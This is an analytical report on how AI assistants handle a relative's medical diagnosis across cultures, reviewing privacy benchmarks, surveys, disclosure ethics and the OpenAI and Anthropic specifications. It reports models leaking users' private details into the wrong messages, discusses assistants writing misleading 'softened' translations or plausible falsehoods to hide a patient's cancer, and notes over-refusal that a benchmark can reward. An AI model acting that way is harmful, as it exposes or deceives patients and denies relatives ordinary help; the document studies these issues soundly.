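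Some scenarios had the speaker contradict a user's white lie. In one, the user turns down a restaurant invitation by claiming to be busy, and the speaker reveals that the calendar is empty. Participants' odds of choosing a more detailed statement were 59% lower when the user had lied, and the Germans objected more strongly than the Singaporeans. The Toronto daughter might likewise resent an assistant that told her father what she had hidden from him. But users in the study lied about their own budget, journey, exercise and plans, whereas she would be hiding her father's illness from him. The finding is a good reason for an assistant not to volunteer a user's secrets to guests, but it does little to justify misleading a patient who asks about his own report.

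Warin and colleagues also gave the scenarios to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, naming either Germany or Singapore in the prompt. None of the three models gave significantly different answers for the two countries. In the scenario of transferring the allowance while at home alone, people most often chose the most detailed statement in Singapore and the least detailed in Germany. All three models mostly chose the middle one for both countries.

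It seems safer to say that the models applied one standard to both countries than to conclude, as the researchers do, that they applied a Western, individualistic standard everywhere. In the allowance example, the models revealed more than the typical German wanted, which does not fit the researchers' conclusion well. The models did adjust to the listener, and were more open with someone alone than in front of a boss. Claude often offered to send a notification to the user's phone instead of speaking. This suits a person with their own phone and account, but on a shared account the notification could reach the wrong relative.

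GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 date from 2024, and newer models may behave differently. Borah and colleagues (2026) compared models with people in five countries and found that the models upheld privacy norms more strictly in casual settings. People made more allowance for what was comfortable or practical. A model with the same tendency might hesitate to explain a father's report to his daughter, although hardly anyone would object.

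### Information about more than one person

Two earlier tests, both from 2024, shaped later measurements of how models handle private information. CI-Bench used 44,000 synthetic dialogues and found that models could understand a setting but struggled when a conversation moved between several settings. PrivacyLens compared models' answers to privacy questions with their behaviour during tasks. Models that answered well did not reliably act well, and leading models leaked private information in over 25% of interactions.

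Such tests usually treat information as belonging to one person. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested models on information about several people at once, such as a group photograph, a shared calendar or a contact list. The study gave eight models 97 short scenarios in which someone is about to share such material. The models had to identify the sender, the recipient, the main subject and the other people affected, decide whether the information belonged to more than one person, and judge whether sharing it would be appropriate.

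Six of the eight models recognised more than 90% of the time that the information belonged to several people. The models were worse at identifying the other people affected, and seven scored below 74%. Scores for judging whether to share ranged from about 60% to 96%. The largest model in the Qwen family judged over 90% of the cases correctly but identified the other people affected in only 61% to 64%, so it often judged correctly without identifying whose privacy was at stake.

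If the father's report in the Toronto case included an inherited gene variant, a model would need to recognize that the report also concerns his children before it could weigh their interest in knowing.

A serious limitation of the test, however, is that its scores cannot distinguish good judgment from excessive caution. Every scenario describes an inappropriate disclosure, so the right answer to the last question is always "no". A model that objected to all sharing would get full marks on that question, but it would also refuse to explain the pathology report to the daughter who had to read it for her father. The eight models tested are also from the 2024 Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, and AI models both wrote the scenarios and graded the answers.

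### Stored details in the wrong message

An assistant with a memory can also put a true and useful fact in the wrong message. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) tested models with ten invented users, each with about 147 stored details about subjects such as health, money, work and relationships. The models had to use these details to write messages for about 46 tasks per user, such as applying for a loan or describing symptoms to a hospital. A detail needed in one message could be inappropriate in another.

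The researchers measured *completeness*, the share of necessary details that a message includes, and the *violation rate*. Each model wrote every message five times, and the violation rate is the share of sensitive details that it revealed at least once where they did not belong. A violation rate of 25% therefore means that the model revealed about a quarter of the details it should sometimes have withheld, not that a quarter of its messages contained a violation.

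| Model | Violation rate | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 25% | 57% |
| o3 | 39% | 55% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 44% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46% | 53% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69% | 58% |

GPT-4o leaked the least but also left out the most. Some mistakes were strange, such as telling a university's financial aid office about an increase in the user's blood pressure medication, or telling emergency room staff about a withheld bonus.

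Small risks add up as people keep using an assistant. GPT-5's violation rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40 when it wrote each message once. If a model has a 1% chance of revealing a certain detail in each message, and the messages are independent, the chance that it does so at least once in 40 messages is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. A daughter who stores her father's cancer as family history in an assistant takes this kind of risk each time she uses it to write a work email.

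Instructing GPT-5 to put privacy first and include only what was strictly necessary made it leak less but also leave out more of what the recipient needed. Letting a model reason before it answered worked better, reducing violations with almost no loss of completeness in a comparison of two Qwen models.

Training can also help. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes a training method that kept a small Qwen model's violation rate below 5% after 48 tasks, compared with about 26% for the untrained model. The 2025 rates are therefore a poor guide to what a developer could achieve now.

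The researchers had GPT-5, rather than people, judge which details belonged in which message. GPT-5 played three characters, who cared about privacy a great deal, moderately or hardly at all, and the researchers kept only the judgments on which all three agreed. The characters differ in how much they value privacy, but not in what they think a son or daughter is entitled to know. GPT-5 was also one of the models tested, so its judgments may have favoured it. The stored details describe the user's own life, so the test does not cover relatives who never agreed to have their information stored.

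*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) criticises the published data because many labels are missing, making the results hard to reproduce. Some of the gaps may be deliberate, because Mireshghallah and colleagues left out of the scores any details on which the three characters did not agree, an average of about 56 of the 147 for each task. For family health information, however, the disputed cases matter most, and a test that keeps only unanimous verdicts would leave out the softened translation.

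### What people expect of AI with their health information

Surveys can show what users expect to happen to the health information they type into a chatbot. For *Prevalence Overshadows Concerns?*, Liu, Hu and colleagues recruited 846 people in China in March 2024 to try a medical chatbot and then rate how acceptable it would be for different recipients to get their information under various conditions.

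| Recipient | Ratings of "acceptable" | Ratings of "unacceptable" |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare providers | 68% | 18% |
| Family members | 64% | 22% |
| Government agencies | 55% | 25% |
| The company running the AI | 49% | 31% |

The ratings generally favored letting family members see the information, but more than a fifth were against it. Developers should not assume that Chinese users are happy for their relatives to read everything they tell a chatbot about their health.

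Consent made a large difference, with 88% of ratings favourable when the user had agreed. People were much less accepting if the recipient would store the information or pass it on. The table probably overstates how accepting people are, because 74% of participants said they had assumed consent even when judging the other conditions. Their average rating was 0.57 on a scale from −2 to +2, compared with 0.35 among those who had judged each condition separately. The sample was also young, with 79% under 35 and only about 1% over 55.

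*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. Of these, 82% considered their chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, and 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT. Each person judged 30 short descriptions of someone else obtaining their conversations. Asking for consent, making the data anonymous and removing identifying details each made the sharing more acceptable. The type of recipient, such as a hospital or a technology company, made no detectable difference.

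The two research teams asked different questions about different recipients, and the American survey did not include relatives, so the Chinese participants' concern about who received the information may not reflect a cultural difference. Consent was important in both surveys.

In both surveys, however, the person who consents is the person the information is about, so the results don't show whether people in the Toronto father's position would accept a daughter's consent in place of their own.

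### Family disclosure across cultures

None of these studies tests whether a model can handle a relative's diagnosis appropriately for families with different norms. Such a test may exist, but a developer cannot cite these results, even together, as evidence that an assistant would treat the Toronto family well. PrivacyLens found that what models say about privacy is an unreliable guide to what they do, so a model might describe the customs of Nanjing accurately and still send the report to the brother.

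*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) includes a question about a 63-year-old with pancreatic cancer who feels positive about "beating this by Christmas". New scans show that the disease is progressing rapidly, and the patient's spouse is waiting anxiously outside the room. The model must decide whether to give the patient the full prognosis that day or withhold some details to maintain hope. The researchers used the question to look for bias by checking whether a model's answer changed when they modified the request. The question concerns what the doctor should tell the patient, not whether the spouse may make that decision.

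### What a name, a language or a location reveals

Models can often tell where a name comes from. *Who Does This Name Remind You of?* (2026) cites a method that recognised the cultural origin of names with 93.1% accuracy. But a name's origin is weak evidence of what the person wants to know about an illness.

In the Los Angeles survey of 800 people, telling everyone the diagnosis would have gone against the views of 226, and knowing their ethnicity would have reduced that only to 214. If the assistant had guessed ethnicity from names with 93.1% accuracy, and its mistakes were spread evenly over the other three groups, it would have gone against the views of about 223 people, three fewer than by telling everyone.

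*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) tested six ways of signalling who a user is, including a name, an explicit description and the style of earlier messages, and found that the choice of signal can change what a model does. A model might therefore treat two people with the same background differently because only one of them signed their name.

The user's language is a good guide to which language the assistant should answer in but a poor guide to privacy norms, as the failure to distinguish Algeria from Saudi Arabia suggests. Location is more useful because it helps to identify the hospital and the laws that may apply. But in the smart speaker study, the subject mattered more than the country. Changing the country from Germany to Singapore changed the odds of wanting more detail by 25%, while changing the subject from bus times to health reduced them by 80%. An assistant can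 usually identify the subject from the request without guessing the user's culture.

A user may also state a cultural norm outright instead of leaving the assistant to guess it, but *The Culture Within* (2026) warns that such statements can be outdated, stereotyped or wrong. It cites research showing that models often accept what a prompt says over their own knowledge and tend to agree with users' beliefs. If the daughter writes that Chinese families never tell a patient about cancer, the assistant may agree, even though most patients in studies from mainland China wanted to know their diagnosis.

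## Handling a request about a relative, step by step

An assistant that can't reliably tell what a family expects can still handle most requests well by checking a few facts in order. It first works out who is asking, about whom, and who will read the answer. It then considers whether anyone new would learn something about the patient, what the patient has said they want, and whether anyone could be harmed. Then it can help, ask a question, limit its answer or decline.

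### The steps and the cost of getting them wrong

The user, the patient and the reader may be three different people. The Toronto daughter asks what "stage III" means so that she can understand it herself, but she requests the translation for her father to read. An assistant that misses this may write a blunt explanation that he ends up reading, or a soothing one when she needs facts to plan his care. On a shared account, it may also mistake his question for hers. Asking who is typing would prevent that, but repeated asking becomes tiresome, so the assistant should ask only when the answer would change what it does.

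Information can reach someone new through a message, a notification or the assistant's own memory. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes Liv, an AI agent that joined a group chat among friends. Liv could violate contextual integrity just by being helpful, because everyone in the chat would see anything it revealed. It could also store what the friends said, although they had agreed to talk to a person, not to have software process their words. An assistant in a family chat would face the same problem if a cousin asked how the father was. Overlooking a recipient exposes the patient's information, usually permanently, while imagining extra recipients leads the assistant to refuse harmless requests. The assistant should also check whether its answer would keep information from a patient who is relying on it.

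If answering would give information to someone new or keep it from the patient, the next step is to consider the patient's wishes. What the patient says in the conversation is the best evidence of these, and a relative's report is weaker. A representative may be entitled to the information, but in many places that authority begins only when the patient can no longer make decisions. Wishes also change, and *Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma* advises doctors to check at important points in treatment whether a patient who declined information still doesn't want it. An assistant that believes a false report can take away the patient's control over who learns the diagnosis, but requiring proof can delay help for someone like a woman who manages her husband's medicines because he has dementia.

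The assistant should look for danger even when nobody new would learn anything, because secrecy can be dangerous too. This is worth the risk of insulting a worried relative with a false alarm, since a missed danger can get a patient hurt. Relatives may also fear that the news would kill the patient. According to the glioblastoma article, doctors may withhold a prognosis for such a reason only in rare cases, where distress might leave a patient suicidal or unable to make decisions. The article recommends frequent visits afterwards, which an assistant can't provide, so it should direct the relative to the patient's doctor.

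When the assistant declines, it should decline only the part of the request that causes the problem and say so. If it declines too much, the relative will turn to a program that checks nothing. The whole procedure also needs testing. Hu and colleagues note that even the published strategies for doctors facing a family's request for secrecy lack strong evidence.

### Ordinary caregiving questions

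A son asks whether his mother can take paracetamol with her blood pressure tablets. The assistant should answer without asking about her consent or reminding him about privacy. He already knows what she takes, nobody else will learn it, and a wrong guess could harm her.

Asking for proof of permission would also do little good, because a husband with bad intentions can say that his wife agreed. If 1,000 relatives ask ordinary questions and ten of them mean harm, a check would bother 990 people needlessly and stop only those of the ten who admitted what they were doing. The assistant should ask questions only when a request gives a specific reason for concern, such as a stolen password or a text meant to mislead the patient.

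### Telling, withholding or asking

Suppose someone has a patient's diagnosis and doesn't know whether he wants to hear it. Let *p* be the probability that he does. For illustration, give unwanted disclosure a cost of 30, unwanted withholding a cost of 10 and asking a cost of 2. Disclosure costs the most here because nobody can take it back. The expected costs are then:

- telling: 30(1 − *p*)
- withholding: 10*p*
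- asking: 2

Asking is better than withholding when 10*p* is more than 2, which means *p* is above 0.20. Asking is better than telling when 30(1 − *p*) is more than 2, which means *p* is below about 0.93.

The pooled finding that 89.6% of cancer patients in mainland China wanted to know their diagnosis falls inside that range. At that value, the expected loss is 3.12 for telling, 8.96 for withholding and 2 for asking, so it is still worth asking. The margin is small, though. Hu and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 80.7% to 94.7%, and at the upper end the expected loss for telling falls to 1.59, which makes it the best choice. Telling is also the best choice at the 95% that *Breaking Bad News in Ethnic Settings* found among patients in northern Sri Lanka.

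More generally, if *T* is the harm of unwanted disclosure, *W* the harm of unwanted withholding and *A* the burden of asking, then asking is best when *p* lies between *A*/*W* and 1 − *A*/*T*.

| *T* | *W* | *A* | Asking is best for *p* between | Best choice at 89.6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 2 | 0.20 and 0.93 | Ask |
| 30 | 10 | 1 | 0.10 and 0.97 | Ask |
| 30 | 30 | 2 | 0.07 and 0.93 | Ask |
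| 30 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 and 0.83 | Tell |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 0.20 and 0.80 | Tell |
| 30 | 10 | 8 | No value | Tell |

Withholding is the worst choice at 89.6% in every row. With the original values, a family that can't bring itself to ask should tell the patient whenever *p* is above 0.75. At 89.6%, withholding would be the best choice only if unwanted disclosure were rated more than 8.6 times as bad as unwanted withholding, and asking were rated very bad too.

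The calculation assumes that the question reveals nothing. If there is a probability *g* that it gives the diagnosis away, the expected loss from asking is 2 + 30(1 − *p*)*g*. When *p* is 89.6%, with the original loss values, asking is better than telling only if *g* is below about 0.36.

The calculation also treats "knowing" as all or nothing. In the Japanese survey *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and prognosis*, 2.7% of the public wanted no information about a cancer diagnosis, but only 28.9% wanted everything about the diagnosis and prognosis without delay. So *p* could be 0.97 or 0.29, depending on what there is to tell. The three options don't cover people who wanted to hear the news later or together with their family. The calculation also leaves out the relatives' distress, the damage a lie does to trust, and any treatment that can't wait. A survey of other patients is only a starting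 point for estimating what one man in Toronto wants.

### Asking without giving the news away

*Responding to Requests for Non-Disclosure of Medical Information* (Chaitin and Rosielle, 2009) suggests that before test results arrive, doctors ask patients whether they would like to hear the results or would rather the doctor talked to their children, and whom they want in the room. An assistant helping someone prepare for a parent's biopsy could suggest that they ask the parent a similar question: "When the results come, would you like the doctor to tell you directly, or to talk to me first?"

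If the result has already arrived, Chaitin and Rosielle advise the doctor to start with what the patient already knows. The doctor might tell a patient that she came to hospital because she wasn't eating and that the team has been looking for the cause, then ask whether she wants to hear more or have the doctors talk to her family. Her relatives are present, know the wording in advance, and have agreed to respect her answer.

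The Toronto daughter can't pretend the result is still on its way, because her father brought the report home. She could say, "I can go through your hospital letters with you line by line, or deal with them myself and tell you what you need to do. Which would you like?" This question covers all his letters, so it gives away less than a question about one. It will work better if she says it in the tone she would use for a dental bill. The assistant should warn her that he may still guess.

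Chaitin and Rosielle also suggest asking the relatives, for example, how the patient has taken bad news before, and whether they object to the patient hearing the news at all or only to how it would be told. The assistant could ask the daughter whether she wants to spare her father the diagnosis or only the word "cancer". If it is only the word, a gentler translation may be enough.

### Withholding, softening and deceiving

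An assistant can hold back a diagnosis in several ways, which leave the father believing different things.

| What the assistant does | Example | What the father can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't volunteer | He asks when his appointment is, and it tells him only that | Nothing about the result |
| Declines to answer | "I'd rather your doctor explained the result." | There is something he hasn't heard |
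| Softens the words | "They found a malignant tumour. It hasn't spread to distant organs, and they want to treat it." | He has cancer |
| Deceives | "It's an ulcer." | He doesn't have cancer |

*The Definition of Lying and Deception*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to hold a belief that one knows or believes to be false. A lie also requires an insincere statement, as Carson explains in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*. A person can therefore deceive without lying by making a true statement that implies something false, leaving something out, or staying silent.

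The softened translation may therefore deceive the father even if every sentence in it is true. People expect a translation to include everything important in the original, so leaving out the tumour implies that the report doesn't mention it. A note headed "part of your report" could leave out the tumour without implying this. Whether software can intend to deceive is debatable, but the daughter's request makes her purpose clear, and the assistant would be writing the text that achieves it.

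Cox and Fritz (2016) argue in *Should non-disclosures be considered as morally equivalent to lies* that deliberately keeping relevant facts from a patient is morally much the same as lying. Their argument is about doctors, whose job includes informing patients, so it applies less to an assistant when the father has asked it only about an appointment. It does apply once he asks about the report or relies on the assistant to translate it.

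In *Lay attitudes toward deception in medicine*, 41.5% of respondents thought it worse to give patients false information than to mislead them with true but incomplete information, 16% thought the reverse, and 42.5% thought the two equivalent. Yet when they judged specific medical cases, many accepted partial disclosure in some of them, and very few supported an outright lie.

An evasive answer may also fail to keep the secret. In *Say Something Else*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models draft replies that protected a user's private details in 792 invented situations. Another model played the recipient and asked two natural follow-up questions. After these questions, the share of details that a reader could work out exactly rose by 11.8 percentage points when the replies were vague, 8.3 points when they avoided the subject, and only 3.9 points when they substituted a plausible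 falsehood. A father who gets a vague answer will probably keep asking, which will push the assistant toward inventing something.

Xiao and colleagues defend such substitutions as a way for users to manage what others learn about them. They limit the defence to the user's own information and exclude medical settings where an accurate diagnosis affects treatment. One of their examples breaks the first limit by replacing a colleague's misconduct with a false story about another employee. The father's diagnosis is not his daughter's information, and his treatment depends on it, so the defence doesn't cover telling him that he has an ulcer.

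### Replying to the daughter

If the father has told his daughter that he wants to be spared the details, the assistant can write a version that leaves them out, as long as it contains nothing false. If she doesn't know what he wants, it could reply:

"I can make this gentle and avoid the word 'cancer', but I don't want to write something he'd take for the whole report if it hides what they found. Has he ever said how much he wants to know? If not, I can help you ask him. For today, I could write a short note that gives his appointment time and says you have the full report and will go through it with him whenever he likes."

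The note openly leaves out the diagnosis and gives him a way to hear the rest. This is consistent with the AMA's advice to doctors, which allows them to give information gradually but requires a definite plan so that they don't delay it forever. His next appointment with the surgeon would be a natural deadline for telling him.

The assistant has only the daughter's word that her father would hate the question, and if she is wrong, he could make decisions about his treatment while believing that he has no serious illness. A defender of family-led disclosure could still object that the assistant should defer to her knowledge of her father. The daughter may be right about him, and a note that mentions a "full report" may frighten him more than a plain translation would. This is a real drawback of the reply, but she can avoid it by telling him in her own words or by saying nothing for now.

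### Replying to the father

When someone on the family tablet asks in Chinese what "my report" says, the assistant could reply:

"This is the report on a stomach biopsy. If it's yours, I can tell you what it says. Would you like to hear all of it now, or go through it with your daughter or your doctor?"

If he wants to hear the result, the assistant tells him that the biopsy found stomach cancer, which is advanced but has not spread to distant organs. It also offers to help him prepare questions for his surgeon. It doesn't need to mention his daughter's request. If he asks whether she tried to hide something, the assistant can say that it would rather he asked her, but it shouldn't deny it.

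If patients who want to know are ten times as likely to ask as those who don't, the father's question raises *p* from 0.896 to about 0.99 and reduces the expected harm of telling him to about 0.34. Offering him a choice first is still worthwhile because it takes only a few seconds, gives anyone else using the tablet a chance to say so, and lets him call his daughter into the room. *Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma* similarly says that when patients ask at a first visit how long they will live, the doctor must answer as accurately and completely as possible but may first let them reconsider. If the father has already said "tell me everything", the assistant should skip the offer.

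If the assistant answers directly, an old man may learn from a screen that he has cancer, alone, while the daughter who was looking for a kinder way to tell him is in the next room. A person who loves him would probably do it better. But he has already asked, and the assistant can't bring her into the room unless he wants her there. A vague answer would leave him just as alone, and still wondering.

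### Sending the brother his copy

The brother in Nanjing would learn something new from the photograph, and nobody has asked the father whether he minds. The assistant could tell the daughter, "I'll send it once your father is happy for your brother to have it. Shall I draft a message saying you'll call tonight?" From a family-led point of view, this treats a son like a stranger. But the daughter can still send him the photograph herself, so the reply only slightly inconveniences her.

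This caution has some support from research on how people feel when someone else's AI agent shares information about them. In *Not My Agent, Not My Boundary?*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 169 people in the United States about 61 situations in which one person passes on private information. Participants imagined being the sender, the recipient or the person concerned, and either a human or the sender's AI assistant did the sharing. They judged nine versions of each message. One situation concerned a friend who had survived violence by a partner. The vaguest version said that "a friend of mine" was settling into a healthier routine, while the fullest gave her name, the park where she jogged and the support centre she attended.

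Using an AI assistant made people warier of names and other identifying details, but did not significantly change how much sharing they accepted overall. It also reduced agreement among people judging the same message. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, average agreement fell from 0.43 to 0.31 for senders and from 0.51 to 0.35 for recipients. The drop from 0.37 to 0.32 for the people the information was about was not significant.

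*CIDER* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used the same survey and reported that 74% of responses accepted the vaguest, anonymous versions but only 29% accepted the most detailed versions with a name. It also tested whether models could predict a person's answers from that person's earlier choices. Given six earlier situations, GPT-5.4 was right about 72% of the time, compared with about half the time for guessing. An assistant that relied on such predictions instead of asking would be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

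These results apply only loosely to families. Every situation came from a collection of privacy violations, all the participants lived in the United States, and nobody sent a message. When a message about someone else identified that person, the amount of detail made less difference to whether people accepted it. Removing the father's name would not make him anonymous, since his son knows who "Dad" is. Trimming the brother's copy of the report may therefore matter less than getting the father's agreement.

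### A clinic visit, a private result and a harmful drug

A son is taking his mother to a heart clinic on Thursday. He lists her medicines and asks the assistant for a one-page summary and some questions for the doctor. The assistant should write both, because the page is for the people treating her and she is letting him come, which suggests she accepts his involvement. HIPAA allows hospital staff to draw the same inference. However, *UW 105*, a health privacy policy at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, requires staff to get the patient's agreement first if a sensitive diagnosis or family trouble might lead the patient to object.

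The assistant should write the summary from what the son typed and not add anything his mother has discussed on the family's shared account, such as her drinking. The summary may then lack something the doctor needs, so the assistant can suggest that his mother read it and add to it herself. If the son wants to include a line asking the doctor to speak only to him, the assistant can suggest that his mother make that request.

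Suppose a husband uploads a screenshot of his wife's hormone test and writes, "She doesn't know I got into her account. Is she pregnant?" Because he says he got into her account secretly, and the result could put her at risk, the assistant could reply, "I can't interpret a result she hasn't shared with you. If she'd like help with it, I can explain it to her, or to both of you. If she's ill right now, I'll help you get her care if you tell me what's happening." If he had written instead that his wife wanted help with her thyroid results, the assistant should have answered.

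The assistant should not guess at his motives, or send his wife an alert that he might see first. It is fair to object that refusing penalises him for being frank, since he could get an answer by uploading the same numbers without the confession, and that refusing gives her only weak protection. But an assistant that answers after the confession knowingly helps him spy on her, which it would have no reason to suspect if he had asked an ordinary question about hormone levels.

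In the last case, a woman believes that surgeons removed a harmless lump from her breast. It was cancer, and her children have hidden this from her. She now has hot flushes and asks the assistant whether she can take her sister's oestrogen tablets. Oestrogen can make some breast cancers grow, and the pathology report that her son uploaded is still in their shared account. The assistant should warn her at once, without waiting for the family's permission:

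"Please don't take the oestrogen. Something in the medical records I have could make it dangerous for you. Call your clinic before you take anything for the hot flushes. I can tell you the reason now, or your doctor can explain it."

If she asks for the reason, the assistant should tell her. She could easily ignore a general warning against taking other people's medicines, or get her own prescription from a doctor who doesn't know her history. Her family might still prefer the general warning, since it would be true and keep the secret. The specific warning will probably make her suspicious, and her children may have to explain themselves that evening. If the report turns out to belong to someone else in the family, the warning will have caused her an afternoon of worry and a phone call.

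## Writing and testing a specification for norms that vary

An assistant will reliably ask the Toronto father what he wants to know only if its developer has decided that it should. Developers set out such decisions in a *specification*, a written statement of how a model should behave, and use it in training. The best-known examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Both give general guidance on privacy and honesty but leave much of what to do about relatives to the model's judgement.

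### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI published the current edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI) explains that models need good judgement for situations their instructions don't cover. The Spec now has five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) says that care includes attending to the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. The assistant should therefore consider the father even while his daughter is giving the instructions. But the norms of a Toronto hospital and those of a Nanjing family are both relevant to his report, and an instruction to follow relevant norms doesn't settle which to follow.

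*OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes the five levels of authority that a rule in the Spec can have. Nothing in a conversation can override a Root rule. OpenAI sets System rules for particular products or age groups. Developers can change Developer rules, users can override User rules with an explicit instruction, and Guidelines no longer apply whenever the context makes a different wish clear.

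These levels rank people by their relation to the product, so a patient who isn't using the assistant has no level. If OpenAI made "ask the patient first" a User rule, the daughter could override it with one sentence, and her father would not know he had lost that protection. The rule on side effects has a similar gap. It requires explicit and specific permission before the model harms other people beyond what social norms allow, but that permission presumably comes from the user. Whether sending the brother his copy goes beyond social norms also depends on the society.

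A Root rule could close the gap. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI's explanation of what Root rules are for now puts more emphasis on preventing the exposure of private personal information. But many families would not consider it exposure for a son to learn that his father has cancer.

OpenAI has also added guidance to its Model Spec on context, which includes past conversations, stored memories and files. The model should not use or mention context "merely because it is available" (quoted in KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). It should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred, and should not treat a single request as a lasting preference. If the daughter asks for gentle wording once, the assistant should not conclude that her father must always hear softened news.

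OpenAI names contextual integrity as the standard. In its example, a woman tells the model that she is pregnant and later asks it to draft a message to her colleagues, which must not reveal the pregnancy. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The pregnancy example seems open to that complaint, because the woman is both the user and the person the information is about. It doesn't show the model what to do when a daughter wants to tell her brother about their father's health.

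In a more useful example from OpenAI, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. OpenAI treats both ordering it at once and flatly refusing as violations. The model should ask whether the user means to make an exception. By the same reasoning, if the father once asked his family to spare him bad news and now asks what his report says, the assistant should check whether he wants to hear it.

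The transparency rules are harder to apply on a shared account. KIberblick reports that the model should give complete and accurate answers to questions about how it used context. If the father asks why the assistant mentioned his daughter, a complete answer might reveal that she had asked for a translation that left out the word "cancer". The assistant has no reason to withhold this if it treats all the messages as coming from one person, but if it identifies the father as a different user, it has to weigh the daughter's confidentiality against his question.

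An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allowed some evasiveness for the sake of whoever might be listening. When asked whether the tooth fairy was real, the model could answer that some people believe in it and some don't, because a parent might be reading with a child. A 71-year-old man who asks about his biopsy deserves a better answer. The same edition barred the model from contacting a third person uninvited, so an assistant that disagreed with the daughter's plan could not have messaged her father about it.

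These documents describe intentions. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, but favour rules where errors would be severe, where the model's judgement may be unreliable, or where people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. All three reasons support a rule against giving a patient false information about his health. He might skip treatment as a result, current models are poor at estimating cultural norms, and any relative can claim that a custom requires the lie. How to raise the subject with a frightened father is better left to the model's judgement.

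The constitution distinguishes *principals*, whose instructions Claude follows, from third parties, whose interests it should consider. While the daughter is typing, she is a principal and her father is a third party. Once he takes the tablet, he becomes a principal too, although Claude may not notice. Askell and colleagues also ask Claude to respect a user's decisions about matters "within their own life and purview". What the daughter says to her father is within her purview, but patient-led and family-led norms differ on whether his diagnosis is.

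Under the constitution, Claude should basically never deceive anyone it deals with, even with a white lie, but whether it may help a user deceive somebody else is mainly a question of harm. Claude therefore could not tell the father that he has an ulcer. It is less clear whether Claude could write the softened translation, because the daughter asked for it but her father will take it as a faithful account of his report.

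The constitution treats privacy as one of many values that Claude should weigh, with no fixed ranking. It also says Claude should act in ways that people from many traditions could reasonably accept, and avoid flattening the differences between them. This favours asking the father what he wants over guessing from his background, but it leaves Claude to decide what to do if his children say that asking him would be cruel.

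### Six ways to encode a norm

A developer who wants more precision than this has several options, which differ in the information they need and in how they fail.

| Method | Input | What the assistant does | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| General principle | A sentence such as "respect the norms of those affected" | Interprets it for each request | Treats similar families differently |
| One fixed rule | A rule such as "never leave out a diagnosis" | Applies it to everybody | Overrides patients who want to be spared |
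| Table by country | The patient's country and the kind of information | Looks up the norm | Mistakes a resident for a typical citizen |
| Default that the patient can change | A starting rule and the patient's stated wish | Follows the default until the patient changes it | Lets a relative change it, or never tells the patient about it |
| Household settings | Choices saved for each family member | Applies the saved choices | Gives control to whoever holds the password |
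| Learning from many societies | People's judgements of sample cases | Predicts which answer they would approve | Follows whichever group supplied the most judgements |

A general principle works only if the model follows it. In *From Black and White to Gray*, Mireshghallah describes an analysis of privacy errors by older models. In 51% of the errors, the model identified something as private and then revealed it anyway.

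A fixed rule is easier to check, but it can affect behaviour in cases its writers never considered. Askell and colleagues worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help might learn to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. A model trained always to ask for consent before discussing a relative could learn the same thing, and a son with a question about his mother's blood pressure tablets would get less help as a result.

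A country table soon becomes unmanageable. A table for 90 countries, ten kinds of illness, four kinds of relative and three levels of detail would need 10,800 entries. Researchers have evidence for very few of them, so the developer would have to guess the rest, and the table would look more precise than it is. Every entry would also need updating as norms change.

A default that the patient can change needs much less information, and it lets the developer admit that the starting rule may be wrong for a particular person. Household settings extend this to several relatives. A woman might save "my sister can see everything, my husband only appointments". She should be able to make or withdraw that choice privately, because a notice telling her husband that she has cut his access could put her in danger. The assistant should also confirm choices with the patient, since a daughter may have set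 up her father's tablet and filled in his preferences.

### Pluralistic alignment

Researchers who want models to serve people with different values call the problem *pluralistic alignment*. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three forms of it:

- An *Overton* pluralistic model takes a question and presents the whole range of reasonable answers.
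- A *steerable* model takes a question and a perspective, and answers from that perspective.
- A *distributional* model takes a question and a population, and gives each answer as often as people in that population would.

An Overton answer would suit the daughter if she asked whether she should tell her father. The assistant could explain why some families wait, why many patients want to know, and what she might ask him. But an Overton answer fails when the assistant has to act, because the assistant can't both send the report to her brother and withhold it. It would also fail as a reply to the father, because an overview of opinions on whether patients should hear that they have cancer would reveal his diagnosis.

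A steerable model could follow the norms of either Toronto or Nanjing, so the result depends on who chooses. If the daughter chooses, her father may lose information he wants. If he chooses, steering works much like a default that the patient can change. Steering can still fail if the model acts on a caricature of the chosen perspective.

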